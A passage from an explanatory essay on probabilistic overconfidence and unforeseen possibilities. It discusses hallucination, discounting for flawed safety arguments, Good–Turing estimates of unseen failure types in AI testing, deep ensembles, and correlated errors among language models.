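Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that no training could prevent all such mistakes. He distinguishes false memorization, in which a model contradicts facts in its training data, from false generalization, in which it extends a pattern to new cases where the pattern fails. Developers can in principle correct the former. He thinks the latter is inevitable in an open world, by which he means one where the future may not resemble the past. (His "closed world", where it does, is not Reiter's.)

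Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training after the text-prediction stage. One could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". Xu agrees that "I don't know" would prevent many errors, but he doesn't want a machine that says it whenever the answer isn't in its records. A machine that goes beyond its records will sometimes be wrong.

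Even if he is right, inevitable error doesn't imply inevitable overconfidence. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects food every morning until the day the farmer kills it. The turkey was bound to be wrong once, but it didn't have to be certain. If it had been 99% sure of breakfast on each of 100 mornings and got it on 99, it would have been perfectly calibrated.

An open world rules out any guarantee of calibration, because the error rate on new cases may be lower or higher than on past ones. Unfamiliar cases are often harder, though, so a system that is as confident about them as it was about past cases will usually be overconfident.

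### Telling the explanations apart

Five changes to a test could help to distinguish these explanations. The table gives the effect on overconfidence that each explanation most naturally predicts:

| Explanation | Offer "something else" | Unpack ways of being wrong | Give feedback | Reward accurate confidence | Move to unfamiliar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Falls if an outcome was missing | Falls, especially for wrong answers | Falls if surprises are regular | Little change if nobody can name what is missing | Rises |
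| Random error | No change | No change on average | Falls if people learn to avoid extreme numbers | Falls if people take more care | Rises if judgements get noisier |
| Choice of questions | No change | Falls on these questions, but people become too unsure on ordinary ones | Same as for unpacking | Little change | No change if both sets are random |
| Too few examples | No change | Falls if more examples come to mind | Falls if people learn to widen their ranges | Little change | Rises if people know fewer examples |
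| One-sided search | Little change | Falls if the reasons contradict the favourite | Little change | Falls if people search both sides | No clear prediction |
| Training rewards | Falls if choosing it earns credit | Little change | Little change without a reward | Falls sharply | Stays high |

Offering a catch-all option can't reveal omitted causes, and it is a less decisive test for omitted outcomes than it seems. Language models often choose "none of the above" when it is listed, but listing it also suggests that it may earn credit. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model, giving only one of them credit for that answer, and compare them on the same incomplete lists.

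Damani and colleagues came close to a direct comparison of unpacking and rewards. They tested the models trained with each reward both with and without a prompt to analyse their uncertainty before stating a confidence:

| Reward | ECE without analysis | ECE with analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Changing the reward made far more difference than asking for an analysis. This favours the incentive explanation, but the reward also works as feedback. Over thousands of questions, a model can learn how often it is wrong and lower its confidence, just as the camera's owner could correct for badgers without knowing about them. So omitted possibilities may still have caused some of the original overconfidence. Random error has little support in the same study. When the model trained with the Brier penalty analysed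 the same answer several times, it usually gave similar confidence figures, and averaging them helped only a little.

Feedback without a change in rewards has had mixed results in people. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff with 11 sessions of 200 questions, each followed by feedback on calibration. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that people simply learned to report lower numbers. But the improvement didn't carry over to questions with different content. The omission account can explain this, because the rate of surprise differs between subject areas. The choice of questions can also explain it, because one set may be trickier than another. Repeating the experiment with randomly drawn questions in both subject areas would help separate the two explanations.

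The Qwen model had a similar problem with unfamiliar questions. The Brier penalty reduced its calibration error to 0.03 on the kind of question it had practised, but the error was seven times as large on other kinds. It also gave rival answers to the same question confidences that added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right. The model trained with the ordinary reward did worse on unfamiliar questions too, but only because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed near 100%. The model with the Brier penalty is therefore more interesting for the omission account, because it had learned to allow for missing evidence in one setting but made the wrong allowance in others.

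## How much probability should be kept back for the unforeseen?

The Qwen model learned through practice how much to allow for missing evidence, and nobody chose the amount. A forecaster can also set an allowance deliberately, by keeping back some probability in case the analysis is wrong or incomplete. They then need to decide how much to keep back and what to do with it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

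Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of a catastrophe *if* the report's argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001 to the risk, bringing the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possible flaw, so calculating the report's figure to more decimal places would barely change the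 total.

The correction to the wildlife camera is a special case of this formula. If $A$ means that the animal is on the classifier's list, the probability of a cat is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0 = 60%. The last term is zero because an unlisted animal is never a cat. In the safety report, the last term isn't zero, and it includes the risk if the argument fails, which is the number people know least about.

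One objection is that an undiscovered flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported risk is one in a billion, practically any other figure is higher. For the same reason, doubt should lower a probability extremely close to 100%. With the numbers above, a calculated risk of 10% would hardly change.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw by considering the theory, the model built from it and the calculation separately. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the theory was fine but the model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The theory was at fault in Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Both estimates omitted a cause,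 but only the bomb's designers could have found theirs by checking their work against what physicists already knew.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a type of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

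The physicists' argument did contain a flaw. They had reasoned partly from the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. Finding a flaw therefore doesn't always raise the estimated risk, although the correction relied on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

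Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the probability kept back for the unforeseen. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that even if some were stable they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If the first argument fails, the others may still hold. The benefit is smaller if the arguments share an assumption, just as repeated measurements help less when laboratories use the same method.

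### Is a general discount justified?

The blogger Scott Alexander defends this kind of correction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. Programmers make mistakes far more often than once in a billion programs, so someone whose only evidence is this model should be much less sure of the result than that figure implies.

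Alexander also says that a broken model provides no information, so forecasters should divide the probability they keep back according to what they believed before seeing the model. With a prior of 50% and 99% trust in the model, the incumbent's chance is about 99.5%. But he notes that incumbents in the US Congress win about 90% of the time, and with that prior the chance is 99.9%. Both figures are far below the model's, but the challenger's chance is five times as high with the 50% prior as with the 90% prior.

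Under the same rule, some tiny probabilities need no adjustment. Bob's chance of winning a lottery with a billion players is one in a billion. The possibility that the lottery is rigged doesn't raise his chances unless there is some reason to think it is rigged in his favour.

*Advancing Certainty*, a LessWrong post by komponisto, argues that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. The belief that one's model might be wrong needs reasons, like any other belief, and komponisto doesn't think "science has been wrong before" is a good enough one. Physicists now understand Kelvin's mistake and can avoid it, so it is weaker evidence against their calculations than against his. On this view, raising the probability of an outlandish event merely because people are fallible makes it higher than the evidence supports.

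The last point is a good argument against setting a minimum probability for everything. In the formula, an error rate of one in 100,000 calculations adds at most 0.00001 × $P(X \mid \neg A)$, so it justifies a minimum of 1 in 100,000 only if the event is certain whenever the calculation is wrong. A lottery ticket, for example, will almost certainly lose even if its holder has miscalculated the odds. A commenter below the post is therefore wrong to suggest that someone with this error rate shouldn't give any event a probability below 1 in 100,000.

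Minimum probabilities can also be incoherent. Karnofsky (2014) observes in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that they are hard to reconcile with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1. If each of ten million lottery tickets had at least a one-in-a-million chance of being the only winner, the total would be at least 10. He also worries that someone with no idea whether a charity will save 10⁵⁰ lives might, out of modesty, put the chance at one in a million and then conclude that a donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives on average.

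Komponisto is less convincing about track records. Understanding Kelvin's mistake removes one source of error, but Kelvin also knew about some of his predecessors' mistakes. Measurements of the neutron's lifetime are a fairer test because later physicists could learn from earlier ones. Their calibration still didn't improve, which is a specific reason to distrust the next error bar, even if nobody can say what is wrong with it.

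The two posts therefore disagree less than they seem to. Komponisto demands a reason for doubt, and a high failure rate among similar arguments is one. Alexander's lottery example rules out assigning a minimum probability to everything. The posts still disagree about how similar past failures must be to count as a reason for doubt.

### Forecasts of the distant future

Similar cases are harder to find when forecasting something unprecedented. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two conventions for reporting such forecasts. Under "inside view norms", people report what their model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for gaps and flaws in the model that they can't account for directly, which he calls Knightian uncertainty. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might report a probability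 near zero under the first convention and 10% to 30% under the second.

Ngo illustrates such a gap with a person in the early nineteenth century who wonders whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They could compare physics with every science they know or can imagine and still not think of computer science. He suggests that this person might answer "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", and estimate Z from how long they have studied the subject and how well their past predictions turned out.

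Ngo thinks the two conventions cause many arguments about whether AI will destroy humanity. One person says the probability is 90%, meaning that their model contains few paths to survival. The other hears a claim to predict the future with 90% reliability, and they argue about whether anyone can do that. Ngo recommends saying "I see very few plausible paths to survival" instead, because a listener can examine that claim whatever they think about Knightian uncertainty.

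One commenter on Ngo's post would rather call this gap "model error" than "Knightian uncertainty", because Ngo puts a number on it and people often treat Knightian uncertainty as unquantifiable. Another proposes naming the conditions under which the model would break, such as AI research turning out to be hard to run in parallel. This makes part of the reserve testable, much as listing unknowns does. Ngo answers that he has deeper failures in mind, where a concept such as an AI "bootstrapping" itself to greater intelligence turns out not to be useful. It is much harder to list the ways one's categories might be wrong than the ways a quantity might differ from one's estimate.

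*What's this probability you're reporting?* raises a problem for people who report their models' output instead of their overall belief. If the number averages several models, it depends on which models they chose, and listeners who don't know that choice learn little from the number.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere is more pessimistic in *Memo on the grain of truth problem*. He lists well-known frameworks for predicting AI and says what each missed. Robin Hanson, for example, expected the first advanced AIs to be digital copies of particular people, and Eric Drexler expected many specialist systems instead of general ones.

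A framework can miss something crucial and still be useful for many forecasts, so the share of earlier frameworks on the list that failed is a poor guide to how much probability to keep back. If all of them failed, the surprise rate is 100%, and a forecaster who used that rate would keep back all of the probability. The rate also depends heavily on who decides what counts as a failure, which is debatable. For example, Sempere faults Nick Bostrom and others for expecting AI to act as an agent when it has so far been "much more of a tool", but developers now have agents that edit software by themselves.

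David Chapman doubts that a reserve means much. In *The probability of green cheese*, a chapter on the website Meaningness, he considers someone who wants to cross a river in a rowboat. An oar could be missing, the boat could have a hole, or electric eels could attack, and nobody could finish the list. The rower can group everything else as "something else happens", but Chapman argues that this category is a model of the entire rest of the universe. He concludes that probability requires a "small world", an idealization in which the list of outcomes is complete, and that anyone using probability has to judge whether the idealization is sensible.

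He illustrates the danger with an instrument that analyses light from a lunar crater and reports "green cheese" with a probability of 0.9837. No astronomer would believe it; they would suspect a sandwich crumb on the lens or an April Fools' joke. The software's list contains only materials that might be in the crater, so it omits these other explanations.

Chapman's example doesn't show that reserves are useless, though he is right that the software's number can't be taken at face value. If all 500 previous "green cheese" reports had been caused by the instrument or its operators, the astronomer could heavily discount the next one without a model of the universe. Chapman accepts that someone who often uses a rowboat may have good enough estimates from experience. His objection is much stronger for events with no such record, including most of those that Ngo and Sempere have in mind.

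### Choosing a reference class

The obvious way to set a reserve is to count the surprises in similar past cases, called a reference class. For published arguments, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. One study found that journals had retracted about 0.006% of biomedical papers, and estimated that the figure would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

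The largest of these rates is more than 1,000 times the smallest. Retractions undercount serious flaws because some go unnoticed, and many of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes that may not have affected the conclusion. The formula requires the rate of errors large enough to make the estimate unreliable, which neither study measured. Still, even the lowest of these rates is far too high to ignore when assessing a paper's estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk.

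The reference class should also resemble the new case in ways that affect the error rate. The collider's safety argument was long, theoretical and impossible to test directly, so the retraction rate in biomedical journals is at best a rough guide to its reliability.

### The Good–Turing estimate

If each case belongs to a recognizable type, statisticians can estimate the probability of a new type from the types already seen. If a hospital had recorded 200 incidents and used the observed frequency of each type as its probability, it would leave no probability for new types. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the same problem with coloured balls drawn from an urn, where the "missing probability mass" is the chance that the next ball has a new colour.

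Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). If $f_1$ types have each appeared exactly once in $n$ observations, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 18 of the hospital's 200 incidents are each the only one of their type, the estimated chance that the next incident is of a new type is 18/200, or 0.09.

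To see why this works, imagine removing one incident from the file and showing the other 199 to a forecaster. The removed incident would surprise them only if it was the sole example of its type, and that is true of 18 of the 200. In symbols, if type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of the estimate is

$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is exactly the expected missing mass after $n-1$ observations. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average for the next observation, but the difference shrinks as the file grows. (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses the same idea to estimate how much a model's training data leaves out.)

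The hospital's 9% is still a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case average squared error at about $0.61/n$, which for 200 incidents implies a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points in the worst case. Rare surprises are a bigger problem, because the estimate can stay wrong by a large factor however much data there is. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that this can happen unless the probabilities of rare types decline in a regular way. If every type in the file had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which amounts to assuming that the hospital's list was complete.

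The result also depends on what counts as a type. If the hospital files every incident under "something went wrong", no incident can be of a new type. If it records the exact time, ward and staff involved, every incident is its own type and the estimate is 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect in data from sensors that people wore during activities such as walking and sitting. Classifying the data by activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, which left less data for each type.

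With even finer types, about 95% of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues calculated this figure from observed frequencies, which assign no probability to unseen types, so it is the share of the data in types recorded one to four times and doesn't estimate how often something completely new will happen. The useful definition of a type depends on the purpose. For the hospital, two incidents should count as different types if the precautions against one wouldn't prevent the other.

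AI developers could use the same method to decide when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who runs a system on one task after another and records each new kind of failure. The developer wants to release the system once the chance of an unseen kind of failure on the next task is below some limit.

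A developer who checks the Good–Turing estimate after every task and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when it happens to be too low, because the estimate fluctuates. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, stays above the true value at *every* step, so the developer can check it as often as they like. In an experiment on records of real coding sessions, their limit was lower, and therefore more useful, than a standard Good–Turing limit that is valid for only one check.

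All of these guarantees depend on future cases coming from the same source as past ones. The hospital's 9% may be far too low once it buys a surgical robot, just as the camera's correction fails when badgers become common all year round. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose tasks differ from those in actual use, but the developer has to know how they differ, so the method doesn't cover users who start doing something nobody tested.

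### Where should the reserved probability go?

A good estimate of the surprise rate still doesn't say what the surprises will be. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most results on missing mass concern only the total probability of unseen outcomes, and not the probability of each one. The hospital can expect a new type of incident 9% of the time without knowing whether to buy fire extinguishers or backup generators. (This is the practical side of the catch-all's missing likelihood.)

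When the missing possibilities are causes, the reserve may not even show which way to move the forecast. Suppose someone's model gives an event a probability of 90%, and they think there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. Their overall probability depends on how likely the event is in that case:

| Probability of the event if the model is wrong | Overall probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 63% |
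| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 93% |

If the model gives a probability of $p$ and the reserve is $u$, the overall probability can be anywhere from $(1-u)p$ to $(1-u)p + u$. The width of this interval is $u$, but the reserve doesn't determine where in the interval the overall probability falls.

The table also illustrates a reply to Ngo from people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. They accept that their models may be wrong, but say this doesn't make them much more hopeful, because they would expect disaster even without those models. Someone whose fallback is 10% would drop from 90% to 66%, while someone whose fallback is 90% wouldn't move. So two people who agree on how unreliable the model is could still end up 24 points apart. Ngo notes that people often add the whole reserve to the side without the burden of proof, which amounts to choosing the first row. He calls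 this unprincipled, and rewording the question can indeed change which side has the burden.

Spreading the reserve evenly around the centre of a forecast doesn't correct a centre that is too high or too low. Suppose an economist forecasts inflation of 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point, then gives 10% of the probability to a curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of inflation above 8% rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to 1.6%, which is probably more sensible. But the chance of prices falling by more than 2% rises by the same amount, and the central forecast stays at 3%, which is too low if most of the events the economist has overlooked are wars and shortages that raise prices.

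Past surprises can sometimes show which way to adjust a forecast. Nine in ten transport projects in Flyvbjerg's sample cost more than planned, so a planner should add money to the budget instead of widening the range of estimates equally in both directions. Other models can also show which way to adjust. Karnofsky proposes giving each model less weight the more uncertain it is, which moves the answer towards what the more reliable models imply. Suppose a calculation values an investment at $50, with a standard deviation of $40, while the investor's poor track record suggests a loss of $10, with a standard deviation of $20. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, weighting each estimate by one over its variance gives a combined value of $2. If the calculation's standard deviation were $2 instead, the combined value would be about $49.

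Where no record or second model exists, the decision may rest on a guess. Ord and colleagues consider whether the Large Hadron Collider would be worth running if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. If 6.5 billion lives were at stake and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume that without a substantive argument. Komponisto could fairly reply that 0.15% is already a high probability for the end of the world when the only evidence for it is that a proof of safety might contain a mistake.

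Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different, and the reserve counts against running it, only because physicists have already described some ways it might cause a disaster.

Ngo thinks Knightian uncertainty often has little effect on decisions, since people can't plan for possibilities they can't conceive of. Sempere recommends preparing to respond quickly to surprises, although he warns that this takes a lot of resources. Some precautions work against many causes at once. Flying to a wedding a day early protects a traveller against delays from a computer failure, a strike or a cause nobody has thought of, but it doesn't help if the couple has moved the wedding forward by a week.

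## Do ensembles correct for what their members leave out?

A forecaster with no record of past surprises can only guess how far to trust a model. People who build neural networks can instead train several and compare their predictions. If five networks agree about cats but give conflicting labels to a badger, the disagreement warns that their labels for the badger may be unreliable. Averaging their probabilities also lowers the confidence in any one label, without anyone having to decide how much probability to set aside for unmodelled possibilities.

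### How a deep ensemble works

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the usual way to build an ensemble. A developer trains the same network several times on the same data, each time with different random starting values and a different random order of examples. Many different solutions fit the training data well, so the trained networks should differ most where the data leave the answer open. For a new picture, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each label.

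On ImageNet, a single network mislabelled 22.2% of pictures, an ensemble of five mislabelled 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten mislabelled 18.7%. The average penalty for giving the right label a low probability fell from 0.96 with one network to 0.81 with five and 0.79 with ten. On both measures, five networks gave nearly 90% of the improvement that ten did.

Averaging reduces overconfidence for a simple mathematical reason. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ gives label $k$ a probability of $p_{m,k}$, then

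$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}.$$

An ensemble is less confident than its members are on average, unless they all favour the same label. It is also usually more accurate than a typical member. Both effects narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ensemble can even become underconfident. This happens whatever made the members overconfident, as long as they sometimes disagree.

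### Measuring disagreement

A common measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities $p_k$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, so a certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits and a 50–50 one has 1 bit. The disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

$$D = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

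Suppose five networks sort pictures into cats and dogs. These are three possible results for a single picture:

| Members' probabilities of "cat" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 from all five | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.97 from all five | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

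The first two ensembles give the same forecast for different reasons. In the first row, some members make confident predictions that conflict with those of other members. In the second, every member's prediction is uncertain, perhaps because the picture is blurred.

When all five members of an ensemble give "cat" a probability of 0.97, their disagreement is zero. They may agree because the picture plainly shows a cat, or because it shows a badger and none of them was trained on badgers.

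Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. It was less certain about letters than about digits, and adding members made it even less certain about letters. But its members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### What an average can and can't contain

If every member of an ensemble gives badgers a probability of zero, so does any average of them. Suppose five versions of a wildlife camera's classifier disagree so much about a photo of a badger that the ensemble gives cat, dog and fox a third each. Those probabilities still add up to one, which leaves none for any other animal.

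An average can, however, produce a forecast that none of its members makes. An equally weighted average of the coin observer's two false hypotheses, 40% and 60% heads, is 50%, which stays correct however long the tossing continues. The observer moved away from 50% because Bayes's rule kept changing the weights on the two hypotheses.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect an ensemble to do better than Bayesian averaging when none of the hypotheses is true, because Bayesian averaging assumes that one of them is true and gradually selects it, while an ensemble combines them. This advantage depends on the members erring in different directions. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the members estimate 40% and 60%, no average of their estimates can exceed 60%.

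### Bayesian neural networks and dropout sampling

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior probability for every possible setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Bayes's rule uses the training data to turn this prior into a posterior, and the network's prediction is the average of every setting's prediction, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it.

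Dropout sampling is one of the least computationally demanding ways to form an ensemble, because it needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed doing this during prediction too, running the same input through the network several times and averaging the results.

Ensembles and dropout sampling both average over versions of a single network design, so the model is misspecified if no setting of the weights produces the right predictions. The results also depend on how each method approximates the average over weight settings. In the test with letters, dropout sampling gave some of them a probability of almost 1 of being a particular digit, and its uncertainty rose much more slowly with extra samples than the ensemble's did with extra members.

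### Could one larger network do the same?

Ensembles did best on heavily corrupted photographs, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensembles' extra parameters alone explained the result. Single networks with twice as many filters, the units that detect patterns in an image, were no more accurate or better calibrated than the original networks under moderate or heavy corruption.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a suitable single network can match an ensemble. They compared four copies of one network with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary photographs and 0.210 on a newly collected set that is harder for such networks. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on the original network for much the same pictures, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set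 and 0.76 on the new one.

The two results are compatible. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that performed as well as the ensemble, whereas doubling the filters in the earlier study hadn't improved the network's performance on corrupted inputs. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy, and still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions.

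Abe and colleagues' other main finding is stronger evidence against the idea that disagreement detects what the members don't know. Members disagree more about unfamiliar images, but each member is also less certain about them. When they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the disagreement was almost the same. The individual networks' probabilities therefore already contained most of the warning that an image was unfamiliar. Ensembles that mixed network designs were also no more robust than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

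The networks had labels for the classes of all these unfamiliar images. The study is therefore evidence about missing causes, such as the effects of blur, but it did not test whether disagreement adds more when the right label is missing.

### The error that disagreement can't reveal

When the networks in an ensemble are larger, their predictions tend to differ less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this a collapse of uncertainty and suggests that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. He recovered some of the lost variation by splitting large networks into different sub-networks.

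Less disagreement would be good news if the members' errors shrank at least as quickly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, examined this by dividing the avoidable error of an average member into two parts. Let $\bar{L}$ be the members' average loss (the penalty for giving the actual next piece of text a low probability), $L_{\text{ens}}$ the ensemble's loss, and $E$ the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. Then

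$$\bar{L} - E = \underbrace{(\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

Averaging the members' predictions removes the visible part of their error, which is larger when the members disagree more. The invisible part remains, and it includes mistakes that the members share and missed patterns that no network of that size can represent.

Both parts shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster, so disagreement revealed a growing share of the error. The share is still small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would be 13% to 33% for models with a trillion parameters, depending on the model family. Allowing for uncertainty in $E$ widens the range to about 10% to 42%. The highest estimate is for pairs of models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen, which differ in more than their random starts.

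Members disagree even less in ensembles that take less compute to train. When members shared the first half of their training and then separated, about 63% of the disagreement disappeared. Training only small add-on modules after the split, instead of the whole network, cut the remaining disagreement by another factor of two to four. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding members for disagreeing. This increased disagreement but made the members worse at predicting text, which cancelled most of the benefit.

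They predict that ensembles will eventually beat single models with the same total number of parameters, but most of the ensembles they tested on ordinary text still did worse than the single models. Their prediction conflicts with what Abe and colleagues' argument suggests.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies may still share gaps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded answers of hundreds of models. On one set of exam questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, usually with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when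 they came from different companies.

Comparing models' agreement on wrong answers with random choice overstates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and would attract even unrelated models. If the answer key is sometimes wrong, two accurate models will also agree on correct answers that are marked as errors. Still, shared mistakes cause the same practical problem whatever their source. For instance, a model that grades another model's answers will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake.

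*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes from this that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

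In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters would. At 0.77, the three models count as 1.2 forecasters, and an unlimited number of similar models would count as only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. The comparison probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because some events are unpredictable for everyone. Two forecasters who both sensibly say 50% will miss by the same 50 points whatever happens.

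Models built for a single purpose have this problem too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control's combined COVID-19 forecast had 34% less error than a baseline, and estimates that the reduction could have been 97% if the individual models had been unbiased and their errors independent. That estimate seems too high, since averaging 28 independent errors divides their typical size by $\sqrt{28}$, or 5.3, which would give a reduction of about 84%. Even so, the combined forecast achieved less than half of that smaller figure.

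Choosing members for their differences can help. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five models, on 113 questions about real events. The best team used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. Grok 4 was third best on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, chose the team on the same questions they scored it on and give no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

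Some ways of combining models create overconfidence. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all three say yes. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of yes are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 80%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a method that estimates each model's reliability without an answer key and weights its answers accordingly. The combination was right 76.9% of the time, 2 points better than its best member, but its average confidence was 99.1%. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, which probably explains at least part of the overconfidence.

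### Why people push crowd forecasts towards the extremes

Averaging cancels some of the random error in human forecasts, as it does in the predictions of networks. But if the individual forecasters are well calibrated, their average will often be too cautious.

Suppose two analysts are forecasting whether two countries will sign a treaty, and both start at 50%. Each has one clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the clues are independent. If both clues point to a treaty, each analyst says 80%, so the average is also 80%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and say 94.1%, but averaging gives the same forecast as one clue alone.

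Forecasters therefore often *extremize* the average, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. One way is to raise the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

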